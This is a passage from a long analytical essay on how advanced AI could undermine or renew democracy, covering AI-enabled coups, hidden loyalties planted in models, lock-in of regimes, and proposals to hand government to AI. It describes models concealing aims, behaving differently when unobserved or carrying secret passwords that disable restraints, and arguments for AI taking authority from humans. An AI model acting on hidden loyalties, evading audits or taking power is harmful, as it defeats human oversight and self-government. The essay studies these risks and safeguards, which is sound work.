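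Norms only work if people act on them, though. In December 1989 Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, sent the army against demonstrators, and the army changed sides. Soldiers in Beijing had obeyed similar orders that June. Both regimes depended on what thousands of armed people were willing to do, whereas an automated army would refuse an order only if its designers had made that possible.

Leverage may matter even more for recovering democracy than for keeping it. Argentina switched between democracy and dictatorship for most of the twentieth century, and its people were repeatedly able to put enough pressure on dictatorships to end them. Citizens without leverage might live under a democratic constitution for generations if nobody broke it, but they might have no way to restore it if someone did. Over the thousand years Garfinkel considered, one such failure in each country would be enough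 to end democracy everywhere.

### Whether owning capital could replace earning wages

If machines earn most of the income, one solution is to let everybody own some of them. Boix suggests "universal basic capital", an idea he traces to Thomas Paine in the late eighteenth century. Each person would get a fixed amount of capital at birth and, as an adult, could spend the returns but not the capital itself. A tax on robots could pay for it. He prefers this to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He thinks a basic income would discourage work and study and might let employers pay less, while managing one's own capital would at least require some effort.

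Either scheme would be expensive. Dorrell cites economists at the International Monetary Fund who modelled a 15 per cent tax on capital income in Britain. In the model, the tax limited inequality and left many households with higher incomes, but households as a whole lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised. Such a loss would be easier to bear if AI had made the country much richer. Owners might also move their capital abroad, unless other countries taxed it too.

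Capital could replace the income people get from work, but it is a poorer substitute for the leverage. Workers can stop production by striking, whereas shareholders who sell their shares only change who owns the machines. A share is also a legal claim, worth something only while courts enforce it, so people who relied on ownership to protect their democracy would be relying on something that itself depends on democracy.

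Since 1982, Alaska has paid every resident an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil money was short, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. Residents sued, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget like any other spending. Receiving the dividend did not protect Alaskans from losing it, but they could still vote the governor out.

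Ownership would give people more leverage if it included control. If millions of households and local associations ran their own AI on their own computers, they could refuse to let a government use it, or use it to organise opposition. This is close to what Drago and Laine want. That leverage depends on small computers remaining useful when other people have enormous ones, because a government with the biggest data centres might be little affected if everyone else switched off their computers.

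People would have a better chance of getting any of this while employers still need their work. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. American dockworkers struck in 2024, and later won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they had asked for. Both groups could bargain because employers couldn't yet do without them. Boix would introduce universal basic capital only after AI had created a permanently unemployed class. If the leverage argument is right, that would be too late, because the unemployed could bargain only with their votes.

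## The argument that a small group could take power with AI

People might lose their leverage slowly as machines replace them throughout the economy, but seizing power would take much less automation. Democracy could end while most citizens still had jobs if one person commanded an army of machines, or an AI company that no longer needed its staff.

### Why coups need so many people

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included its vice-president, prime minister, defence minister, interior minister and the head of the KGB. They confined the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Formally, they commanded nearly every armed man in the country. But Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, denounced them from on top of a tank, and state television showed it. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament,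 and the KGB's special forces refused to storm it. On the third day the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's explanation for why some coups succeed and others fail. Soldiers rarely want to fight other soldiers, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore have to convince the army that they have already won. A small part of the army may be enough if the rest stay in their barracks. By the same logic, the Moscow plotters were in trouble once soldiers had seen Yeltsin defy them and get away with it.

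Officials and workers can also refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army's commanders declined to fight them, but civil servants wouldn't carry out Kapp's orders, a general strike shut down the city, and he fled within a week.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in established democracies. Soldiers there are mostly loyal to the constitution and, just as importantly, expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

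### Obedience, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They mean AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They don't claim that present systems can do this.

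The simplest danger is a workforce of machines that openly obeys one leader. Heads of state are often also commanders-in-chief, so building military robots that follow their orders might sound reasonable. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, and the robots might serve for years before a leader discovered how far they would obey.

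An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve one party while secretly working for another. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this, because once AI does the company's research, there may be no employees left to notice. If each generation of AI builds the next, the loyalty could pass from the company's internal systems to those it sells to the army. In demonstrations, researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims. But the deception is crude so far, and Forethought accepts that secretly corrupting a leading model would be very difficult today.

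Finally, a few people might have abilities that nobody else has. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and safety can be a good reason to restrict access for longer. Davidson, interviewed by Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, gives the example of Anthropic, which reportedly held back Claude Mythos because it was so good at hacking. That may well have been the right decision, but if companies and governments treat much more capable systems the same way, a few hundred or a few thousand people could control them while everyone else knows little about what they can do.

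Forethought estimates that an AI company in 2030 could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matched a human worker. Because the copies would work around the clock, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which it may not. If it were a thousand times less efficient, one company would still have the equivalent of 5 to 50 million workers.

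### Generals, company heads and elected leaders

These dangers apply differently to a military coup, a seizure of power by a company and an elected leader's gradual removal of checks.

With enough autonomous weapons, a general could attempt a military coup without persuading any soldiers to join him. The whole army wouldn't have to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else stepped in. The risk therefore depends largely on how quickly armies let machines fight without human operators, who are now responsible for making sure the machines are used legally. Armies are cautious about this, but a war or a frightening rival would probably make them less so.

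A private seizure of power has little precedent in a modern democracy. Building a private army takes thousands of people and a lot of time, so the state will notice. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its research and then its factories, and becomes so rich that the government tries to break it up. Its chief executive then turns the company's robots against the government. This is the hardest of the three to believe, because the company's factories and data centres would be on the state's territory, and the government could act long before the company was strong enough to resist. Davidson answers that AI might improve very quickly through better software alone, without new buildings for anyone to see. Employees could warn people, but not once AI had replaced them. The OpenAI staff's threat to leave in 2023 would have had little effect if AI had been doing their jobs.

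Elected leaders have a better record of success. Hugo Chávez led a failed military coup in Venezuela in 1992 and went to prison. He won the presidential election of 1998, and over the next two decades he and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, brought the courts, the electoral authority and much of the media under their control. Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of a completed "executive coup". Such a takeover is hard to resist because it has no obvious starting point. Each step may be legal, so a soldier or official may never receive an order that they clearly ought to refuse.

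AI could help such a leader through routine administration. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a president could have every opponent's taxes audited and every critical newspaper's permits checked. He could also use AI to replace officials who might delay an order or tell a journalist about it. None of this requires military robots, and some of it may not require AI much better than today's.

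In *AI and Political Freedom* (2026), Matthew Botvinick connects this danger with the present weakening of democracy. According to Arab News, he expects AI to harm democratic institutions where they are most vulnerable and to be useful to leaders with authoritarian ambitions, though he thinks people can still protect their political freedom. If he is right, the same AI would be more dangerous in a country whose legislature and courts had already stopped resisting the executive. V-Dem rates the American legislature as a weaker check on the president than it used to be, so a president who deployed obedient AI soon would meet less opposition than earlier presidents would have. But Chávez and Maduro dismantled Venezuela's democracy without advanced AI, so AI may matter less to whether leaders attempt this than to whether anyone can undo it afterwards.

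### Dickens's stronger claim

Michael Dickens goes further in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*. He thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) will probably lead to a global dictatorship whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first, and even if it does exactly what its controllers want. Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds it, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The superintelligence can defeat the army if the president sends it, and the programme head can refuse if Congress orders him to give up the system. Liberal democracy would then exist only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

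This argument requires a superintelligence that can defeat everyone else combined, giving its holder what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and somebody who can direct it alone. If the system followed major orders only when Congress, a court and the head of the programme had all approved them, the head could not use it to seize power. Dickens's conclusion therefore depends on the premise that nobody will manage to divide control of the AI.

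He allows for two exceptions. Democracy might survive if AI improved slowly, everyone received each new generation, and no generation was strong enough to defeat all the copies of the previous one. It might also survive if the superintelligence refused orders that violated people's liberties, but a few people would still decide how to train it, and someone would need to be able to oversee them as they did.

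One reader replied that J. Robert Oppenheimer built an atomic bomb and didn't take over the United States. That is a fair point about motives, since most people in charge of such a programme would probably hand it over to their government. It is less reassuring about what the technology makes possible, because a superintelligence could do much of the work of government officials and a bomb can't. American presidents have long had sole authority to order a nuclear attack, but they have still needed Congress to pass laws and officials to carry them out.

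Dickens says he cares more about individual liberties and property rights than about voting. A kind ruler with a superintelligence could protect those liberties and even keep holding elections. But citizens couldn't remove him, so democracy would survive only in form.

In a follow-up, *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens sketches a way to keep power spread out. Everyone gets a capable AI assistant, developers improve it slightly, everyone gets the new version, and the cycle repeats. A developer that kept a new version for itself would have to fight the older versions held by the rest of the world. He gives this "maybe a 1–10% chance of working" and would much prefer an international treaty to pause development.

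Suppose an AI force's strength is its computing power multiplied by the quality of its model. A developer with a fifth of the world's AI chips would need a model more than four times as good as everyone else's to defeat them all combined. With half the chips, it would only need a model slightly better than theirs. Giving everyone the latest model would therefore not keep power balanced if one developer owned most of the chips.

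### Whether control of the AI can be divided

Forethought is more optimistic than Dickens and believes countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts now. It proposes, among other measures, that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers so that no one company could corrupt all their machines.

How well this works depends on what the uncorrupted machines do. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's machines, and each company independently has a 10 per cent chance of having given its machines a hidden loyalty. If a coup needs two-thirds of the machines, the chance that enough of them are corrupt is about 3 per cent, and even then the corrupt machines would all have to serve the same person. But if Singh is right that a minority can win when everyone else does nothing, one corrupt supplier might be enough. The chance of having at least one is 27 per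 cent, compared with 10 per cent if the army had bought everything from a single company. So the other machines, or human soldiers, must be able to stop a coup as well as refuse to join it. Forethought also suggests off-switches that don't rely on the AI's cooperation. The suppliers would have to use different underlying models, or they could all pass on the same hidden loyalty.

Sharing access would prevent a small group from having a superhuman adviser that nobody else could consult. Forethought would make skills such as political strategy available to the public where possible, or otherwise to auditors, company employees and legislators from every major party. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect important systems, and would keep weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies. But access would still be unequal if a legislator had the same AI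 model as the president and a thousandth of the computing power. Wide sharing also gives criminals and terrorists more opportunities, which is one reason Dickens considers his own plan risky.

Another approach is to build AI that won't break the law for anyone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their employer but not constrained by law. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent imagined a president ordering the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the soldiers would have a duty to refuse, and courts could punish them if they obeyed. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no one can meaningfully punish an AI henchman, so its developers would have to train it to refuse illegal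 orders.

Because the law imposes duties only on persons, O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors" that have duties but not necessarily rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this legal status its central innovation. Developers wouldn't need to translate every law into computer code, since language models can already read and reason about statutes. Congress could enforce the requirement to follow the law by funding government AI agents only if they had passed tests of their compliance.

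An AI agent might pass those tests and behave differently when nobody was watching, or have a secret password that disabled its restraints. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan treat these as unsolved research problems. It may also be unclear what the law requires. The Moscow plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that the constitution therefore made his vice-president acting president, so a law-following army would have had to decide whether to believe them. An army that always deferred to the country's highest court would let the judges stage a coup, whereas people today would presumably ignore a court that claimed the right to run the country.

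Law-following AI therefore protects best against blatant crimes, such as assassinating a rival or shutting down parliament by force. It would do less against someone like Chávez, who could get a friendly legislature to change the law and friendly judges to approve the change.

All these safeguards require outsiders who can check what a company has built. Forethought wants independent auditors to search for hidden loyalties, with access to a model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code used to train it. The auditors might still miss one if the company's AI was much more capable than theirs. The company could also limit what the auditors tell everyone else, as Anthropic did when it removed much of METR's evidence in 2026.

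Dickens's premise is therefore too strong if it means that nobody could divide control of a superintelligence. It is more convincing as a prediction of what will happen if governments do nothing, because each safeguard takes work and a leader who wants power has reason to resist it. The safeguards would also have to be in place before the AI could help with a coup. Forethought hopes that powerful people will support the safeguards because no one yet knows who would otherwise end up in charge, but that argument will be less persuasive to anyone who becomes confident of winning.

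### Why such a seizure might be permanent

Dictatorships usually end because foreigners defeat them, their leaders die, their people's values change, or their supporters turn against them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI as capable as people could remove all of these causes. A government run by loyal AI wouldn't depend on human supporters. Its AI officials wouldn't age, and if one came to hold different views, the government could replace it with an earlier copy. If the government already dominated the world, it would have no foreign rivals and could watch everyone closely enough to stop new ones from emerging.

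The government could also preserve its founders' wishes in great detail by storing an AI that understood them and could judge new cases. Computers can protect such information by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five. This works only if the errors are independent. If every copy drew the same new conclusion from experience, a vote wouldn't reveal the change, so the government would also need to consult copies that had never had that experience. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain about preventing this kind of drift than about storing information.

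They still conclude that such institutions could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they hardly discuss whether anyone would choose to build one. It is unclear from history how much difference immortal rulers would make. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if he didn't age.

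Seizing one country wouldn't be enough for this kind of permanence, because other countries could still oppose or outlast the new regime. A coup in the country with the best AI is more worrying, because the coup's leader might go on to dominate other countries. He could secure his rule for a few decades and use that time to make it more secure still, so he wouldn't have to plan for a million years from the start.

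*Liberalism Forever* is more hopeful, arguing that people who fear lock-in underestimate how well liberal institutions have steered societies past similar predictions of crisis (Goldstein and Salib 2026). That record is encouraging, but in those earlier crises rulers still needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* offers a more unusual reply, suggesting that people seldom commit to never changing their minds and that a completely secure ruler would probably become a better person. Some rulers might, but people who seize power are not a random sample of humanity, and a ruler can change his mind about almost everything without deciding to give up power.

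The same technology could also preserve a better institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest one that would resist every source of change except a few that people endorsed, such as democratic voting. Citizens could then change any policy through elections that no one could abolish. Its builders would have to get the voting rules right the first time, or leave a way to correct them that a would-be dictator couldn't use.

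## The argument for government by well-aligned AI, and the democratic replies

If no one can safely command a superhuman army, one option is to build it so that it takes no orders. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, explores this idea and several bolder ones in *Against Against Handover* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A handover means giving AI systems final authority over government decisions. Alexander finds it plausible that this would be good for people if the AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably has the aims people intended.

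### The state as a service provider

Alexander separates his view from "successionism", which he considers very bad. Successionists believe that AIs should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even if the AIs kill people or override human interests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, mentions a milder, related argument by Ginevra Davis that humanity's purpose may be to build the superintelligence that succeeds it. "Handoverism" is the view that human interests come first and that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve them better than politicians do.

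Alexander starts from the liberal idea that the state exists to help individuals pursue their own goals. It provides coordination, public order and redistribution as services, like rubbish collection. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would eventually use robots, so he asks why the presidency should be the one public job closed to automation. He suspects that people resist because they want someone of their own kind in charge. But white Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 presumably weren't looking for a president who resembled them.

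The comparison with a contractor leaves out how people decide what the service should be. A city can check whether a contractor has emptied the bins, but no inspection will show which voters are right about how much the state should redistribute. Even if an AI could carry out a housing policy far better than any minister, that wouldn't give it a special right to choose between cheap homes and open countryside.

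Some people who build AI expect it to end up governing, though they don't much want that. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view. She had spent a few weeks talking to people in San Francisco, so the figure is an impression rather than a survey result.

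### Five proposals, from AI soldiers to an AI god

The weakest of Alexander's five proposals, "Kemalist AI", leaves elections and human politicians in place. He accepts that AI could remove the leverage that workers and soldiers now have over would-be tyrants. He doubts that dividing control of the machines would be enough, because even if the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve orders to an AI army, they could agree to rule as an oligarchy. He would rather give the machines the belief in democracy that human soldiers have now.

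Alexander worries that the defenders of freedom must win every time, because a dictator needs to win only once. Suppose power is split among three office-holders, and in each four-year term each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being willing to join a plot. The chance that all three are willing in any given term is only one in a thousand, but the chance of this happening at least once in a thousand years is about 22 per cent. Three allies from one party would be much less independent, which would raise the risk. However, an AI army would also have to stay loyal through every repair and retraining, so its risk of failure would accumulate in the same way. This counts against Alexander's remedy unless machines' values are far more stable than politicians'.

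The proposal's name recalls Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. The republic's army came to see itself as the guardian of his secular constitution, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. After the 1960 coup, the new regime hanged the deposed prime minister, Adnan Menderes. AI soldiers that guarded democracy would also need some idea of what democracy is, and they might enforce that idea against a government the voters had chosen.

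In "President Claude", Alexander goes a step further and imagines a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. The candidates in 2028 are four leading American politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10, which can't lie, wants nothing for itself, consults anyone wiser, and has policy views closer to yours than any rival's. He asks whether you would vote for it.

You might, but the hypothetical can't be true for everyone at once, because a Claude 10 that supported a right to abortion would be closer to one voter on that issue and further from another. Alexander makes a better argument about the dangers of the alternative. He expects that fifty more years of decline in American politics at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. He also worries that corrupt candidates could win with AI-optimised propaganda, and that an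 AI army would then faithfully protect the result.

In the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen has an AI representative. You might train yours by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a political commentator and saying where you disagree with them. It then votes as you would if you were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate. You can override it. Alexander wants to avoid both unrepresentative politicians and voters who have no time to read the laws. He illustrates the second problem with an invented Californian ballot measure, the End Homelessness Act, which gives one cent to ending homelessness and $10 billion to the interest group behind it.

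The fourth proposal is the "Night Watchman", the usual name in political philosophy for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud. If the term has its usual meaning here, an AI would prevent violence and conquest and leave people to run everything else, much like the superintelligence Yudkowsky hoped would set background rules. The strongest proposal is "God", which Parekh describes as asking a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

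| Proposal | What the AI decides | What happens to elections |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Which orders to use force it will refuse | They continue as now |
| President Claude | Whatever an elected president decides | They continue, and the AI can lose |
| Parliament of Angels | How to cast each citizen's vote, unless the citizen overrides it | Citizens no longer need to elect legislators |
| Night Watchman | How to prevent violence and conquest | They can continue within its limits |
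| God | Everything | They continue only if the AI allows it |

Elections clearly survive in the first two proposals, but they depend on AIs continuing to respect them. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows Daniel Kokotajlo's distinction between trusting AIs enough that they could betray us and letting them make the decisions. Kemalist AI requires that trust but leaves most decisions to people. Alexander admits it is still a form of handover. He says people already rely on human soldiers in the same way, and that relying on AI would be "just more final".

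### Yarvin's chief executive

Curtis Yarvin, a software developer who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007, also thinks of government as a service business, but he would put a human in charge. In the system he calls "neocameralism", shareholders own the state and appoint a chief executive with full authority. Residents are customers, who have no vote but can move to a competing state. His *Patchwork* (2008) proposes cryptographic locks on the army's weapons, so that shareholders could disarm a chief executive who refused to leave.

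Yarvin's chief executive resembles the ruler Alexander most fears, one who commands an obedient army and answers to very few people. Whoever held the keys to the weapons could take the state from its shareholders. The right to leave offers little protection, because a ruler can close the border, as East Germany did in 1961. Alexander would remove the human ruler's discretion over force and Yarvin would free the ruler from voters, but both judge a government mainly by what it delivers.

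### Results and equal standing

Many arguments for democracy appeal to its results. Voters can remove bad rulers without a civil war, and the economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. An AI that prevented famines and corrected its own mistakes more reliably than elected governments would do better by the standard these arguments use.

Other people value democracy because it treats citizens as equals who rule together. A British woman without a vote in 1900 would have had a complaint about having no say even if Parliament had passed every law she wanted, and better government would not have answered it.

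In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal expect that an AI better than most people at all mental tasks would probably be better at governing too, and they see this as the danger. Clubs, schools and government agencies would first let AI make and enforce their rules. Because it did this well, they would be tempted to let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually to let it set their priorities. Democracy could end this way even if the AI were perfectly obedient and nobody staged a coup.

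Under Alexander's "God", though, all humans would be equally powerless, so no citizen could dominate another. If equal standing means only that no citizen outranks another, an impartial AI might achieve it better than a democracy in which rich donors have politicians' attention. Defenders of democracy need the other part of Lazar and Pascal's idea, that citizens govern together, which no ruler can do for them.

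A newsletter essay from Forethought makes a more ambitious case from results, arguing for a handover to "philosophically reflective" AIs because they would be more likely to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit an enormous moral error. It answers the objection that this disenfranchises humans by saying that the default future might disenfranchise far more beings, including conscious AIs, and that giving AIs basic political rights would be one way to hand over. If those rights included one vote for every copy of a program, a company running a billion copies would have more votes than India's entire electorate had in 2024.

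In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the old idea that a good despot would be the best ruler. He thought people who never took part in public decisions would become passive and lose the ability to think about them. His argument is also about results, so a well-aligned AI could try to answer it by leaving some decisions to people for the sake of their development. The AI would then be deciding how much freedom was good for them, as parents do with children.

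### Rule by experts and rule by algorithm

Long before AI, people wanted to replace politicians with something more competent. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, an interview with Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore connects Silicon Valley's "government by machine" with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to run the economy.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he objects to rule by experts. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows you need an operation still needs your consent. Estlund thinks political authority requires a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people won't agree on which experts should rule.

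Estlund's objection applies to AI even if the machine is right. Alexander's Claude 10 is better "in every measurable, empirical way", but citizens would first have to agree on what to measure and how much weight to give each measurement. The objection is strongest against "God" or an unelected night watchman. An AI that won a fair election could answer Estlund's question by saying that the voters chose it. Estlund also cares about results up to a point, since he thinks democracy's authority depends on its doing better than picking policies at random.

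John Danaher extended Estlund's argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and constrain the decisions people make. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can take part in the procedure and understand it. If a tax office used software whose reasoning nobody could follow, its decisions might be excellent and still lack legitimacy. Danaher doubted that people would resist systems this useful, or that keeping humans involved would fully solve the problem. Newer AI can explain its decisions in plain language, but this helps only if the explanations give the real reasons.

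### Rejecting a handover without another plan

The argument reached the heads of AI companies in November 2026. In a post on 22 November, reproduced in NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Warns Of 'Superintelligence'*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he called for technology that gives all humans more agency, and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

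Wang runs a laboratory that is trying to build superintelligence. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should force it to. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and governments to negotiate an international agreement with China.

A few days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humans would and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured a handover. In his reply, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he noted that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions.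 Even if they were right, he wrote, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and the same goes for government by AI. His argument therefore doesn't depend on democracies governing better than AI.

But principles don't stop a handover that nobody has decided on. Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay adapted from his Harvard lecture, describes the same competitive pressure as *Gradual Disempowerment*. Ball expects a company's owners to hand control to AI once human managers only slow the company down. Ministries might do the same in an arms race.

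Zvi Mowshowitz therefore complains that the companies' plan is "No Plan". *Being Against Handoverism* considers Boaz Barak's suggestion that aligned AIs should help people monitor other AIs and stay ahead of misaligned ones. This would need a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. That may be too gloomy, but Wang and Amodei need to explain what would keep people in charge when delegating to AIs is advantageous.

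### Who sets the AI's aims

Even a perfectly aligned ruler has to be aligned with some particular set of values. Alexander suggests that the AI soldiers might all be copies of George Washington's mind, "perfectly fair and just". But Washington enslaved people all his adult life, so a country that had built its permanent guardians from the best man of 1789 might have had trouble abolishing slavery.

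At present, companies write the aims. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked around 1,000 Americans to help update the "constitution" that guides Anthropic's AI, Claude. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that the company decides whether and how to use such advice. Lazar and Pascal likewise distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, because whoever invites the input also decides which questions are open. They expect investors, who have put in tens of billions of dollars, to set the agenda, so they want a well-funded public developer alongside private ones.

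Giving the job to the government creates a different problem. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain threat, and Anthropic sued. Defence undersecretary Emil Michael complained about depending on a supplier that wanted "to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". He had a point, since nobody elected Anthropic, but a government that could remove every restraint from its AI would have the obedient army that Alexander fears.

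AI companies replace their models every few months, so voters who elected Claude 10 might find Claude 11 in office without another election. In a remark quoted in thezvi's *AI #191*, Hanson also wonders how companies will respond when powerful people press them to slant the AIs in charge of something important.

### What Albania's AI minister has done

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement and rid government tenders of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website. According to official figures, it had helped issue 36,600 digital documents and provided nearly 1,000 services. Diella's avatar, in traditional dress, then addressed parliament, and opposition members protested.

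Rama said that decisions about tenders would move to Diella step by step, but when he announced the appointment, the government gave no details of how humans would oversee it. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so legally it was a tool of the prime minister and did not take over a ministry.

That October, Rama said that Diella would have 83 "children", one assistant for each Socialist member of parliament, to take notes and suggest replies to opponents. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* warns that legislators who use AI mainly to write party leaders' positions into law give up their own power to those leaders. In December, a court put the director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging there. The case shows why an incorruptible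 machine isn't enough if the people who maintain it can be corrupted, though it is no evidence that Diella made a corrupt decision.

### Whether citizens could take power back

*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might eventually return decisions to humans, and advises people not to dismantle their own institutions in the meantime. This is sensible advice, but citizens who have to wait for a ruler to return power can't remove that ruler, even if it is likely to be generous.

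A legal right to override the AI might not be enough. Lazar and Pascal cite decades of research on automation to argue that people who do nothing most of the time can't step in at critical moments. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators lose their skills while the machine does the routine work, and then have to take over when something unusually difficult happens. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died.

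Airlines make pilots practise in simulators. A government could similarly require human officials to run each ministry without the AI for a few weeks every year, though it would be under pressure to cancel the exercise whenever the AI's absence caused harm. Powers that nobody uses can also disappear in practice while remaining in law. British monarchs can still refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since 1708, and a king who tried it now would cause a constitutional crisis. Citizens who had accepted an AI's decisions for a century might likewise have a legal right to overrule it that they could not use without causing a crisis.

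An advantage of Kemalist AI is that if voters dismissed President Claude and it refused to leave, an independent army of AI soldiers could enforce the result. But the soldiers would need a different design from the president's, or the same fault might lead both to ignore the election.

### Whether one vote can bind later generations

Suppose 90 per cent of voters approved a permanent handover of government to AI after a fair campaign. The other 10 per cent would have lost an ordinary vote, but the decision would also bind people born later, who had no say in it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. Madison replied that this would cause constant uncertainty,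 and that later generations also inherit benefits from earlier ones.

Madison's reply is a good defence of ordinary constitutions, which people can amend, but a weaker defence of lock-in. A vote on AI rule every 19 years would respect Jefferson's principle, but voters could use it to end AI rule only if people still knew how to govern. The vote would also give a charismatic politician a regular chance to persuade voters to switch off the machines that constrained him.

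Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that abolishes human dignity or democracy, so Germans already live under decisions that most of them were too young to make. The ban mainly protects their ability to decide everything else. If it worked, Kemalist AI would bind later generations in much the same way, while "God" would make those other decisions for them.

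## The argument that AI can renew democracy

AI could help citizens govern, rather than govern for them. Democracies struggle to let large numbers of people hear each other. If everyone at a town meeting of 100 people speaks for three minutes, the meeting takes five hours. With a million people, it would take nearly six years without a break. Representative government avoids this by having a few hundred people do the talking, but Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, point out that ordinary citizens then lose much of their part in the discussion. If software could accurately report what a million people think, citizens might regain some of that part.

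### Attention, translation and scale

Few voters have time to read a 300-page bill, and few legislators could read 50,000 letters about it. Public debate also favours people who already know the right vocabulary. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes Sharoff's proposal to use AI to put official documents into plain language and to help people turn an everyday experience into an argument. Sharoff warns that the AI may add bias or falsehoods when it does this.

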